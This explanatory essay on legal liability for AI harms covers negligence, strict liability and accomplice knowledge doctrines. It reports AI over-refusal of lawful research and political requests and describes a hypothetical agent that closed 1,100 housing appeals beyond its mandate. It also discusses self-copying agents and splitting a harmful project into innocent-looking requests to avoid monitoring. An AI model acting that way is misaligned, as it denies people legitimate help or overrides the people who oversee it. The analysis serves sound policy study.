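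Another argument is economic and concerns whether to run a system at all. The firm in the Hand formula example faced a 1% chance of a $500 million loss and could monitor its system for $2 million. Suppose monitoring halves the risk, and the system earns $4 million before the cost of monitoring.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $4 million | $4 million |
| Monitoring | –$2 million | –$2 million |
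| Expected damages | $0, because the firm took reasonable care | –$2.5 million |
| Expected profit | $2 million | –$0.5 million |

Under negligence the firm monitors, runs the system and keeps $2 million, while other people bear an expected loss of $2.5 million. Under strict liability it would either shut the system down or look for a better precaution. That is the right result only if the firm's earnings reflect the system's full value to society.

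*AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to the U.S. Senate for the Institute for Law and AI, would leave much of existing law alone and recommends strict liability only for a few kinds of catastrophic harm. Developers and some deployers would be liable for harm from attacks on critical infrastructure and from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The statement lists elections as an example of critical infrastructure, so the proposal might cover the president's attack on the electoral roll. If it did, the developer would have to pay even if the president had deceived it.

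Arnold also wants strict liability for harm from models that act on their own, by copying or altering themselves or by "self-directed goal-seeking". If a legal rule requires intent or personhood, the law should impute liability to a responsible human or company. The idea is sound, but the category's boundaries are unclear. The agent that closed 1,100 appeals chose its own method but was pursuing a target the manager had set, so a court could decide either way on whether it was self-directed.

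None of these arguments applies easily to slow losses of public control. The housing office's software never escaped, since the office bought it and gave it the files. Using AI to process paperwork is common, even if training a frontier model may not be. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of physical injury and property damage, which leaves out the city's loss.

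A commentary in Lawfare makes a different objection, that strict liability and comparisons with wild animals draw attention away from the people who make AI. Its author prefers negligence because the court then examines what those people did. This seems right for the housing appeals, where the most useful fact is that someone at the contractor let the agent close appeals permanently. Strict liability would make the contractor pay without anyone having to discover that. But compensation may matter more than the explanation when a sudden accident has many victims.

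### Product laws that still require a defect

Legislators have mostly chosen the milder approach of treating AI as a product. Courts developed strict product liability in the twentieth century because manufacturing processes were, in the words of Justice Roger Traynor of California, quoted in Lawfare, "beyond the ken of the general public". A buyer hurt by an exploding bottle had to show that the bottle was defective, but not which worker had been careless.

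The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps that requirement. According to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the technology makes a defect or a causal link excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

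That would help a patient injured by diagnostic software, but it would do little for the housing applicants, even if a court found the agent defective. The directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, and losing the right to appeal is none of these. The city could not sue for its own loss either, because only individuals can claim.

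The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product law. Claimants would still have had to show fault, such as a breach of a duty of care, so the directive would not have introduced strict liability. Courts could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

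Agent attacks have revived the subject. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament see legislative gaps when companies' experiments harm outsiders. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough. A revived directive on the old model would help people prove who was careless, but the housing case would still depend on what a careful office does.

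Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue developers in federal court. They could sue over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Each claim requires something wrong with the product or with what the developer said about it. The usual American test for defective design is close to negligence.

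The bill is much more lenient toward deployers, who are liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it contrary to its intended use. On a natural reading, the contractor in the housing case did neither, since it left a permission switched on. Yet the deployer decides whether anyone can still reopen a refusal, so the bill is weakest on the party that a law on control-eroding conduct would most need to bind.

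### Measuring a loss of control

In voting cases, a court could count votes and compare maps. People's ability to contest decisions can't be counted this way, and obvious substitutes, such as the number of successful appeals, can mislead. Suppose housing applicants used to file 300 appeals a year and win 60, but after the office automates, they file 300 and win 6. The system may be making far fewer mistakes, or the appeals process may have stopped catching them.

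A regulator could test this by inserting 50 refusals it knows are wrong and counting how many the appeals process corrects. If the old panel corrected 40 of a similar set and the new process corrects 5, the regulator can say how much people have lost. *Gingles* required the same kind of comparison with a feasible alternative. However, the test covers only one office's appeals, and nobody knows how to measure the public's control over government as a whole.

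Harm is harder to attribute when more actors contribute to it. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but it still requires proof of causation. If 1,000 deployers have all dropped human review, each can argue that the loss would have happened without its contribution. A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) defends liability by arguing that AI harms are likely to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and companies. That is plausible for a hack or a poisoning, but the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is diffuse and hard to trace because it comes from thousands of ordinary purchases.

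A legislature can avoid the problem by making each office answer only for its own decisions. The prosecutor would have to prove that people could not get that office's refusals reopened, regardless of what happened at other offices. But if all 1,000 offices hire the same firm of 40 reviewers to hear their appeals, every office might pass the test even though none could take the work back if the firm closed. A regulator that counted the offices without human review would also have to count shared reviewers.

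### Damages for a loss that everyone shares

Even under strict civil liability, a claimant must have a loss that a court can value. An applicant who missed out on a flat may have one, but a resident who never applied does not.

Damages also come only after the harm, when a government that has escaped public control may not enforce a judgment against itself or its suppliers. The LawAI commentary accepts that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one it could never have paid for. That could work for a near miss like an escaped agent, but a slow decline in human control may produce no near miss to sue over. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, favours holding AI companies liable but rejects the growing habit of treating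 liability as a reason not to regulate.

For a shared loss, an order to repair the system is more useful than damages. A court could require the office to reopen the 1,100 appeals and hire people with the power to reverse refusals, with a fixed penalty for each month it fails to do so. The court could do this without anyone calculating what an appeal is worth to the public.

### Innocent changes

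A test based on effects alone cannot distinguish between the housing office, the charity with the free appeals tool, a town that merges two appeal boards to save money, and a legislature that abolishes a planning appeal after winning an election on that promise. All four may reduce people's ability to contest decisions.

The laws that have worked with effects all require something more. The EU's ban requires a manipulative technique, product law requires a defect, and *Rylands* required a dangerous thing that escaped. Section 2 required a voting practice, a racial disparity and a workable alternative. A statute on control-eroding conduct could likewise require both an act and an effect. It could forbid public bodies, and companies working for them, to let an AI system make final decisions about people unless somebody has the power and means to reopen them. The charity makes no public decisions,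 so the rule would not cover it, however many appeals its tool produced.

A due-diligence defence would protect those who took reasonable care but failed anyway. Suppose the city kept a well-staffed panel, and then 20,000 AI-written appeals arrived in a week and the panel stopped functioning. Under a rule with no defence, the city would be liable because the forbidden effect had occurred. With the defence, it could avoid a fine by showing that it had planned for surges and brought in extra staff. The regulator could still order it to get the panel working again.

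A rule based on effect alone would need a separate exception for the legislature that abolishes an appeal, as a purpose rule would. But if any vote qualified for the exception, the president with a loyal majority could quickly get the whole scheme approved. The exception could be limited to changes that are adopted openly and that a later legislature could undo. Abolishing the appeals panel would qualify if the city kept the records and trained staff needed to restore the panel.

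## What counts as knowledge when each request is innocent?

A rule for public bodies and their contractors would not cover an AI company whose general-purpose chatbot only answered their questions. Suppose someone asks the chatbot which of a city's decisions need a human signature. The person could be a new clerk, an auditor, a journalist, or an official who wants to remove the signatures. The request is dual-use, meaning that its answer can serve both lawful and harmful ends, and the company usually can't tell the official from the clerk. If a statute punishes anyone who knowingly helps to erode human control, a court will have to decide what the company knew.

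American courts have long faced a version of this problem in cases about merchants who sold ordinary goods to criminals.

### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

In 1937 and 1938, some 22 illegal stills operated within 50 miles of Utica, New York. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940), a wholesaler named Joseph Falcone sold 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months to grocers who supplied the distillers. He sold far more while the stills were running than before or afterwards. Another supplier refused a distiller credit, telling him, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

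Judge Learned Hand assumed that the sellers knew what their customers were doing, but reversed their convictions anyway. In his view, a seller in a normally lawful trade does not become a criminal just because others exploit it. He must promote the buyer's venture and "make it his own". The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed on a narrower ground in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Prosecutors had charged the sellers with joining a conspiracy among the distillers, and the evidence did not show that they knew of one.

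Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo. Its customer John Tate was a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was getting 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 doses a day. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales that convicted doctors were using it as a source, but the company kept offering bulk discounts. When Tate ordered two strengths on one form, the company sent him the larger lot, told him to reorder the rest on a separate form, and enclosed a sticker about its discounts.

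The justices wrote that the sales would have been "wholly lawful" but for their volume, frequency and repetition and the company's intent to further Tate's project. They distinguished morphine from sugar because a large sugar order may come from a bakery, but hardly any country doctor has a lawful use for 5,000 morphine tablets a month. A buying pattern that would only raise suspicion if the product were sugar can therefore prove that a morphine seller knew of the illegal use, and that knowledge combined with discounts and encouragement can prove intent.

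Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California. He knew that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes, one of whom paid for 500 calls a month, and he told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria*, decided in 1967, found that he had knowledge but not intent. The judges thought a court could infer intent from knowledge in four situations:

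- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example because he charges criminals inflated prices.
- The product has no legitimate use, like marked cards sold to a casino.
- The buyer's orders far exceed any lawful need, or criminals make up much of the supplier's business.
- The crime is a serious one.

A petrol seller who knows that his customer is making Molotov cocktails for terrorists may be guilty on that knowledge alone. But prostitution was only a misdemeanour, and for minor crimes the judges feared the disruption from "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness" more than the offences.

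Under *Lauria*, the seriousness of a customer's crime affects whether a supplier can be convicted for knowingly serving him. If a legislature made control-eroding conduct a misdemeanour, an AI company that knew a customer was planning it could keep serving him without being guilty on that knowledge alone. If the conduct were a serious felony, the company's knowledge might be enough to convict it. *Lauria* also allows courts to infer intent when a supplier charges inflated prices or its service has no lawful use, but these situations rarely fit a general-purpose chatbot, which charges everyone the same and has many lawful uses.

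However, an AI company sells advice, and the California Court of Appeal called a supplier's advice on criminal use "the simplest case" of intent. If the official tells the chatbot that he wants nobody to be able to contest his decisions, and it drafts him a plan, the company has supplied something much more specific than sugar. But a program gave the advice, and perhaps nobody at the company has seen it.

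Conspiracy is probably the wrong charge for an AI company, and aiding and abetting is a better fit. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Samarjian* explains that conspiracies are dangerous because people who have promised to help one another are afraid to back out. Someone who has only bought tools can drop the plan without fearing the supplier, and so can someone with a chatbot subscription.

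### Knowing that some customers are criminals

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family said the companies knew that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had not encouraged it.

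Two years later, the Court decided a similar case, in which Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of aiding dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She had "little doubt" that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. Mexico still lost, because it had not identified the dealers or any particular sale, and the manufacturers sold through independent distributors on equal terms. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. A general accusation can succeed only with evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

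The internet provider Cox knew more than the gun manufacturers. Over about two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. According to Sony, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

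In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Cox. Seven held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution that lower courts had used for over 50 years.

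Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority's rule far too generous. She imagined a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new connection because another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop could sell him one without risking liability. Sotomayor would have let courts infer intent if a supplier was certain, or substantially certain, that its help would lead to a crime. Cox would still have won under her test, because the notices identified connections, not people, and a whole household or hospital may share one connection.

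An AI company would be more exposed to liability than Cox under Sotomayor's test, because it may have a record of everything an account has asked for and received. Several people in an office can share an account, but the company still knows much more than Cox did about what its users are doing. Under the majority's test, the record would hardly matter unless it contained encouragement from the company.

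Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) suggests that *Cox* may have implications for generative AI services. But *Cox* interprets copyright law, where judges created this kind of liability and were reluctant to expand it. The majority also observed that when Congress wants to make people liable for helping others, it ordinarily says so expressly. A drafter who wants AI companies to be liable for help they knowingly give should say so in the statute and define how much they have to know.

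### Statutes that require less than certainty

Federal drug law sets a lower threshold. It is a crime to distribute a listed chemical, such as the decongestant pseudoephedrine, while "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will make illegal drugs from it. The maximum sentence for the most tightly controlled chemicals is 20 years. Courts disagree about how low the threshold is. In *United States v. Kaur* (2004), the Ninth Circuit accepted a test based on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts the defendant knew. The Tenth Circuit looks at the defendant's own beliefs and requires something close to actual knowledge. A shopkeeper who never drew the obvious conclusion could therefore be convicted in California but not in Colorado.

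American export rules restrict some sales if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, and they define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that the use exists or will occur. The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule for existing facts, unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue. For future results, it requires practical certainty, while the export rules still require only awareness of a high probability. Official guidance lists red flags for exporters, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter who notices one must inquire, and can go ahead if there is a satisfactory explanation.

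Both sets of rules depend on lists of dangerous goods or suspicious signs, so a seller can find out when to be careful. A similar list of AI requests would be much harder to write for conduct that erodes human control. Citizens ought to ask the question about signatures, and a government list of suspicious questions about government would discourage people from contesting public decisions.

### When five requests add up to 24%

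Someone can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Whether the requests together give the company knowledge depends on how much each one reveals about the person making it.

Suppose an AI service has 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 of them (1,000 people) has a harmful aim. Half of the harmful users make a certain request, but only a tenth of the innocent users do, so a harmful user is five times as likely to make it. The company receives the request from 500 harmful users and 999,900 innocent ones. Each person who makes the request therefore has about a 0.05% chance of being harmful.

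Now suppose there are five such requests, all equally revealing and independent, meaning that within each group, making one request does not affect a user's chance of making another. About 1 in 32 harmful users will make all five, and so will 1 in 100,000 innocent users. That is about 31 harmful users and 100 innocent ones, so a user who made all five has about a 24% chance of being harmful.

| Requests made by the same user | Harmful users who made them all | Innocent users who made them all | Chance that such a user is harmful |
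|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 999,900 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 250 | 99,990 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 125 | 9,999 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 63 | 1,000 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 31 | 100 | 24% |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 61% |

After one request, the company can be practically certain that hundreds of the people who made it mean harm, even though any particular one almost certainly does not. The gun manufacturers were in much the same position. By the fifth request the company has a short list of accounts, which is closer to the specific knowledge that Sotomayor wanted, but most of the people on it are innocent.

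A 24% chance falls far short of the practical certainty that the Code requires for knowledge of a result. It also isn't a "high probability" in the ordinary sense, since the person is about three times as likely to be innocent as not. It could support a finding of recklessness, which has no fixed percentage threshold, if the possible harm was grave, someone at the company was aware of the risk, and the answers' usefulness to everyone else didn't justify taking it.

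"Reasonable cause to believe" is harder to judge. Courts avoid putting numbers on phrases like this. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an arrest after police found cocaine in a car carrying three men, none of whom admitted owning the drugs. The Court said that probable cause, the standard for an arrest, cannot be reduced to percentages. It also thought the men could well have been in business together, so the case does not establish that one chance in three is enough. Even if 24% justified investigating a user, it would not prove that the user had done anything wrong.

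What happens to the other three-quarters depends on what the company does with its suspicion. If it asks all 131 people what their work is for, the 100 innocent ones lose a minute. If it refuses to answer them, the innocent ones lose the help, and over-refusal does harm of its own. If it sends their names to the police, 100 innocent people come under investigation so that the police can find 31 harmful ones. The company would also miss the other 969 harmful users, who never made all five requests.

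The 24% figure depends heavily on the requests being independent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 innocent users is an auditor, an election official or a reporter whose job involves making all five. A harmful user is still almost exactly five times as likely as an innocent one to make any one of the requests. But about 10,000 professionals now join the 100 innocent people on the list, and the chance that someone on it is harmful falls to 0.3%. The 24% figure could also be too low, if almost no lawful job calls for all five requests. A court that heard the figure from an expert witness would need to know what jobs the company's innocent users do.

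### Structuring and reporting rules in banking

Banking law has more experience with transactions that mean little individually. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several smaller transactions on the same business day are for the same person, it has to add them together. Since 1986 it has also been a crime, known as structuring, for customers to break up a transaction to evade the report, even if each deposit or withdrawal would be lawful without that purpose.

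The leading case, *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), involved a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 of it in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment that large. He then bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, from a different local bank every time. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, but prosecutors must still prove that the customer meant to evade the report.

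Banks and investigators usually see a pattern of deposits before they know its purpose, and the pattern can mislead them. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than $10,000 at a time. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $33,000 from her account, though nobody accused her of any other crime, and she eventually got the money back. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

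A statute on control-eroding conduct could include a similar offence for users who divide a project to hide a forbidden purpose. The auditor who makes all five requests would not commit it, because she isn't hiding anything. The rule that makes banks add transactions together would be much harder to copy, because it compares a dollar total with $10,000, and there is no unit for measuring how far five answers advance a plan.

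Banks must also file a confidential report if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves certain kinds of wrongdoing. A 24% chance of wrongdoing would probably meet this standard. The standard can be low because the immediate consequence is a report rather than a penalty.

A reporting duty also gives courts something definite to punish. Yeast dealers in the 1930s had to tell the government about sales of more than five pounds to one person. In *United States v. Pecoraro*, a supplier named Gross had kept quiet about sales he was obliged to report. The court found that he had taken "an active hand in the distillers' business" and contrasted him with a seller who is merely indifferent.

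When the conduct erodes human control, though, such reports could make matters worse. If the president is trying to escape public control, an AI company that reports suspicious questions to the federal government would be sending them to his own officials. Those officials might be more interested in the journalist who asked about signatures than in the official who wants to remove them. The reports would have to go to a body the president cannot direct, such as a court or an independent inspector.

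### What a company knows when none of its staff do

In 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times. Each time he handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the money in a lump sum. The bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew, so that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

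In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work and knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability just because no one employee understood the whole. The offence also had to be willful, and on that point the court relied not only on pooled knowledge but also on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report.

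Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that later courts and commentators had read too much into the decision, which they saw as being about a bank that avoided finding out. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court rejected pooled knowledge as proof of a company's guilty mind in a civil fraud case. It worried that a company could be liable even if no employee knew, or had reason to know, that a claim was false. The criticism seems right when the pieces of information are scattered across a company. A company that failed to put them together may have been negligent, and calling that failure "knowledge" makes it sound much worse.

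Pooling also fits an AI service poorly. At the bank, all the cheques were in front of one teller. The five requests may be in a log that nobody has opened, and if no employee knows of even one of them, there is no knowledge to pool. A court could adopt the rule O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, that an AI system "knows" whatever users tell it, and then attribute that knowledge to the company. But the company would then know the contents of millions of conversations, including every harmful plan that any user had described in pieces.

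A legislature could adopt a narrower rule that treats the company as knowing what its own monitoring system has flagged, whether or not an employee read the alert. The alert would work like the notices Cox received, except that it would identify an account and a pattern of requests. But a company could avoid this knowledge by switching the monitoring off.

### Choosing not to look

The usual answer to that tactic is the doctrine of willful blindness. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company wanted to make a deep fryer for the American market. It bought a rival's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Then it hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying,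 and he found none.

The Supreme Court held that the company was willfully blind to the rival's patent. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning about it. The Court rejected a looser test that would have made a company liable for deliberate indifference to a known risk. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, thought even the Court's version went too far, because willful blindness is not knowledge and judges should not expand a statute by analogy.

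This test covers an AI company whose engineer says that an account is almost certainly planning to cut off a city's appeals, and whose manager tells her to delete the logs before anyone confirms it. But a company that has never looked at its logs has no such belief about any particular account. It knows only that some of its users probably intend harm. Even at five requests, a 24% suspicion is too weak to count as belief in a high probability. The doctrine therefore doesn't penalise a company that decided at the start not to look.

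Sotomayor had a similar worry about *Cox*. Congress had protected internet providers from some copyright claims if they adopted a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. If knowledge no longer creates liability, providers don't need that protection, and she noted that Cox is now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions. A rule that imposes liability for knowledge discourages monitoring just as it discourages testing, so a drafter could protect companies that monitor reasonably and act on what they find.

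There are also good reasons not to look. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and legal troubles, and many would stop if they thought an employee might read the conversation. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules for banks, but Justice Lewis Powell warned that financial transactions can reveal much about a person's "activities, associations, and beliefs". A chatbot conversation usually reveals more than a bank statement. A system that monitors for threats to public control would also have to record who asks about elections, courts and appeals, and that record would be useful to anyone planning to seize power.

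Lawmakers have sometimes required companies to act on what they know without requiring them to search. American online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, but the statute expressly does not require them to monitor their users. That approach works fairly well for an image, which an employee can recognise on sight, but badly for a project split into five harmless requests, because nobody becomes aware of the project without comparing the requests.

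A compromise would be to have software compare requests within an account, show an employee only the few cases that pass a high threshold, and delete the other comparisons after a short time. Employees would still review some innocent people's requests, and users would have to trust the company to keep to these limits. But this would expose far fewer conversations than general monitoring, and the company could no longer claim to have no means of knowing.

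### Everyone who might send the request

AI companies have to decide how a model should answer long before a court considers what anyone knew. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. Since a model usually can't verify who is sending a dual-use request, the document directs it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work out best across the whole group. If the possible harm is extreme, the model should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to cause it. It can help even if most senders have bad intentions when the harm is minor or the benefits are large.

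Suppose a model receives the same request from 999,900 innocent users and 500 harmful ones. If the answer saves each innocent user $2 worth of time, it is worth about $2 million to them. Suppose also that each harmful user has a 1-in-1,000 chance of using the answer to do $1 million of damage they couldn't have done without it. The expected damage is $500,000, so the model should answer. If the damage would be $1 billion instead, the expected damage is $500 million and the model should refuse, even though the chance that any one sender is harmful is still 0.05%.

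This reasoning is closer to the Hand formula than to any test of knowledge, because it compares the likely harm with the burden of preventing it. It can justify refusing a person who is almost certainly innocent, since a refusal doesn't accuse or punish anyone. A criminal court must be much surer of an individual's guilt before it convicts. But criminal law allows similar weighing when the charge is recklessness, so a company that had honestly weighed the benefits to its users against the harm could argue that the risk it took was justified.

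However, a court shouldn't take the document as proof that the company behaved that way. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect it, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. The result also depends on whether the model assesses the fifth request alone or all five together. Of the people who might send the fifth request alone, 0.05% are harmful, compared with 24% of those who might send all five.

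Unlike every rule about knowledge, considering all the senders together can account for harm that innocent people cause. When 1,000 housing offices ask for help automating their refusal letters, perhaps none of them wants or expects the public to lose control, so a court would find no guilty knowledge. A model that chose the best response for all 1,000 could reasonably help each office on the condition that somebody there can still reopen a refusal. But it would have to work out the combined effect from a single conversation, without knowing how many other offices had already dismissed their reviewers.

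## Does strict liability deter useful work?

An AI company that had to pay for every loss its model helped to cause might turn away all 1,000 housing offices rather than set conditions, even though some of them would have kept somebody to reopen refusals. This would be a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear liability. Any liability rule can have this effect, but strict liability is especially likely to, because a company cannot escape it by being careful.

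### How carefully and how much

A company can reduce the harm it does by taking more care, such as testing a model for longer, or by doing less, such as serving fewer customers. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) explains why the two rules affect these choices differently.

Suppose a firm spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm spends more, and an accident would cost the victims h. The total expected cost is x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays all of it, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. If a court sets the negligence standard at that level, the firm has good reason to meet it, because it must pay for accidents if it falls short.

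But a firm that meets the negligence standard pays only x. Like the firm in the monitoring example, it can therefore ignore its victims' losses when deciding how much business to do. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of motorists who don't speed but drive even when the expected harm to others outweighs their own benefit.

Courts also cannot check every precaution. A judge can find out whether a contractor ran a test, but not how carefully its engineers considered the results. Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability should encourage every kind of care, including the kinds that courts cannot effectively police.

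Strict liability makes a firm take into account all the harm it causes, but the firm may still ignore much of the benefit it provides to others. Suppose a company runs an AI service that helps tenants appeal against housing decisions. It earns $3 million a year after paying for reasonable precautions. The service is worth $10 million to society because tenants get homes they were entitled to and the city spends less on emergency shelter. The company cannot charge for most of that value. The service also sometimes gives bad advice that leads people to miss deadlines, causing expected harm of $4 million.

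Another company's AI service writes thousands of comments on proposed regulations. It also earns the company $3 million, but nobody else gains, so it is worth only $3 million to society. It causes $4 million of harm by burying everyone else's comments. Assume that courts can value both harms and make the companies pay for them.

| $ million a year | Appeals service | Comment service |
|---|---|---|
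| Provider's earnings | 3 | 3 |
| Value to society before harm | 10 | 3 |
| Expected harm despite reasonable care | 4 | 4 |
| Net value to society | 6 | –1 |
| Provider's profit under strict liability | –1, so it closes | –1, so it closes |
| Careful provider's profit under negligence | 3, so it stays open | 3, so it stays open |

Strict liability rightly ends the comment service, but it also ends the appeals service, and losing the appeals service costs society $6 million. Negligence keeps both open. Neither rule can end one and keep the other, because the two providers face identical earnings and identical damages. The better rule therefore depends partly on which kind of service is more common.

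Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. Under negligence, a court could count the tenants' gains when deciding whether running the appeals service was reasonable. In principle, it could also decide that offering the comment service at all was careless, but courts usually examine how a firm did something rather than whether it should have done it.

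A subsidy can keep a useful service open under strict liability. If the city paid each provider for the benefits that the provider could not charge for, the appeals service would get $7 million and stay open, while the comment service would get nothing and close. Even a little over $1 million would save the appeals service. But the city would then be funding appeals against its own decisions and could stop paying when the appeals became annoying, so the money should come from a body the city does not control.

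A cap on damages is cruder. If it reduced each company's expected bill to $2 million, the appeals service would make $1 million and survive, but so would the comment service. Victims of both services would bear the remaining harm themselves.

### Why a company might refuse a lawful request

An AI company has the same problem with individual requests. Suppose it earns one cent from answering a question, the answer is worth $2 to the user, and one answer in a million leads to $50,000 of damage. If the company is strictly liable, it should expect to pay five cents in damages per answer, so it loses money by answering. If it refuses, the user loses the $2 of value but usually cannot sue for it.

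Legal scholars call a version of this collateral censorship. An intermediary that is liable for unlawful material, but not for removing lawful material, tends to remove too much. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) applies the idea to Chinese AI developers, whose government requires them to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. The study gave ten models from China and elsewhere the same political requests, set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place.

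The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express opinions, even when the organisers peacefully supported the government. They refused some criticism that carried little risk of collective action, although they could distinguish it from criticism that carried more. This is what collateral censorship would predict, but Liu and colleagues caution that Chinese models also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them with other models cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

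A law against conduct that erodes human control could create a similar incentive for political and administrative questions. A clerk who wants to merge two approval steps may have a good reason, but a company that is liable for the result gains little from checking.

### How often models refuse lawful requests

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, even though the researchers sent the requests from Australia. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law against insulting the monarch. The Board warns that a model's explanation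 is not reliable evidence of why it refused, and says it cannot determine what caused the pattern.

Some models, including Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, refused none of the flyer requests, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Five leading models also refused much less often, between 1% and 10% of the time, in a test of political even-handedness in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).

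The largest differences appear in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three research requests, putting each request to each model five times. The requests in a set shared the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target changed from a harmless human protein to a riskier one and then to one with clear potential for misuse. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless requests, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while four models refused none.

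A low refusal rate on harmless requests is not always good, since some of the most permissive models also answered nearly all of a separate set of requests that any model should refuse. But a model can be cautious without refusing much harmless work. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the most dangerous group. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the version before it, but no more of the most dangerous ones, because the earlier version already refused them all.

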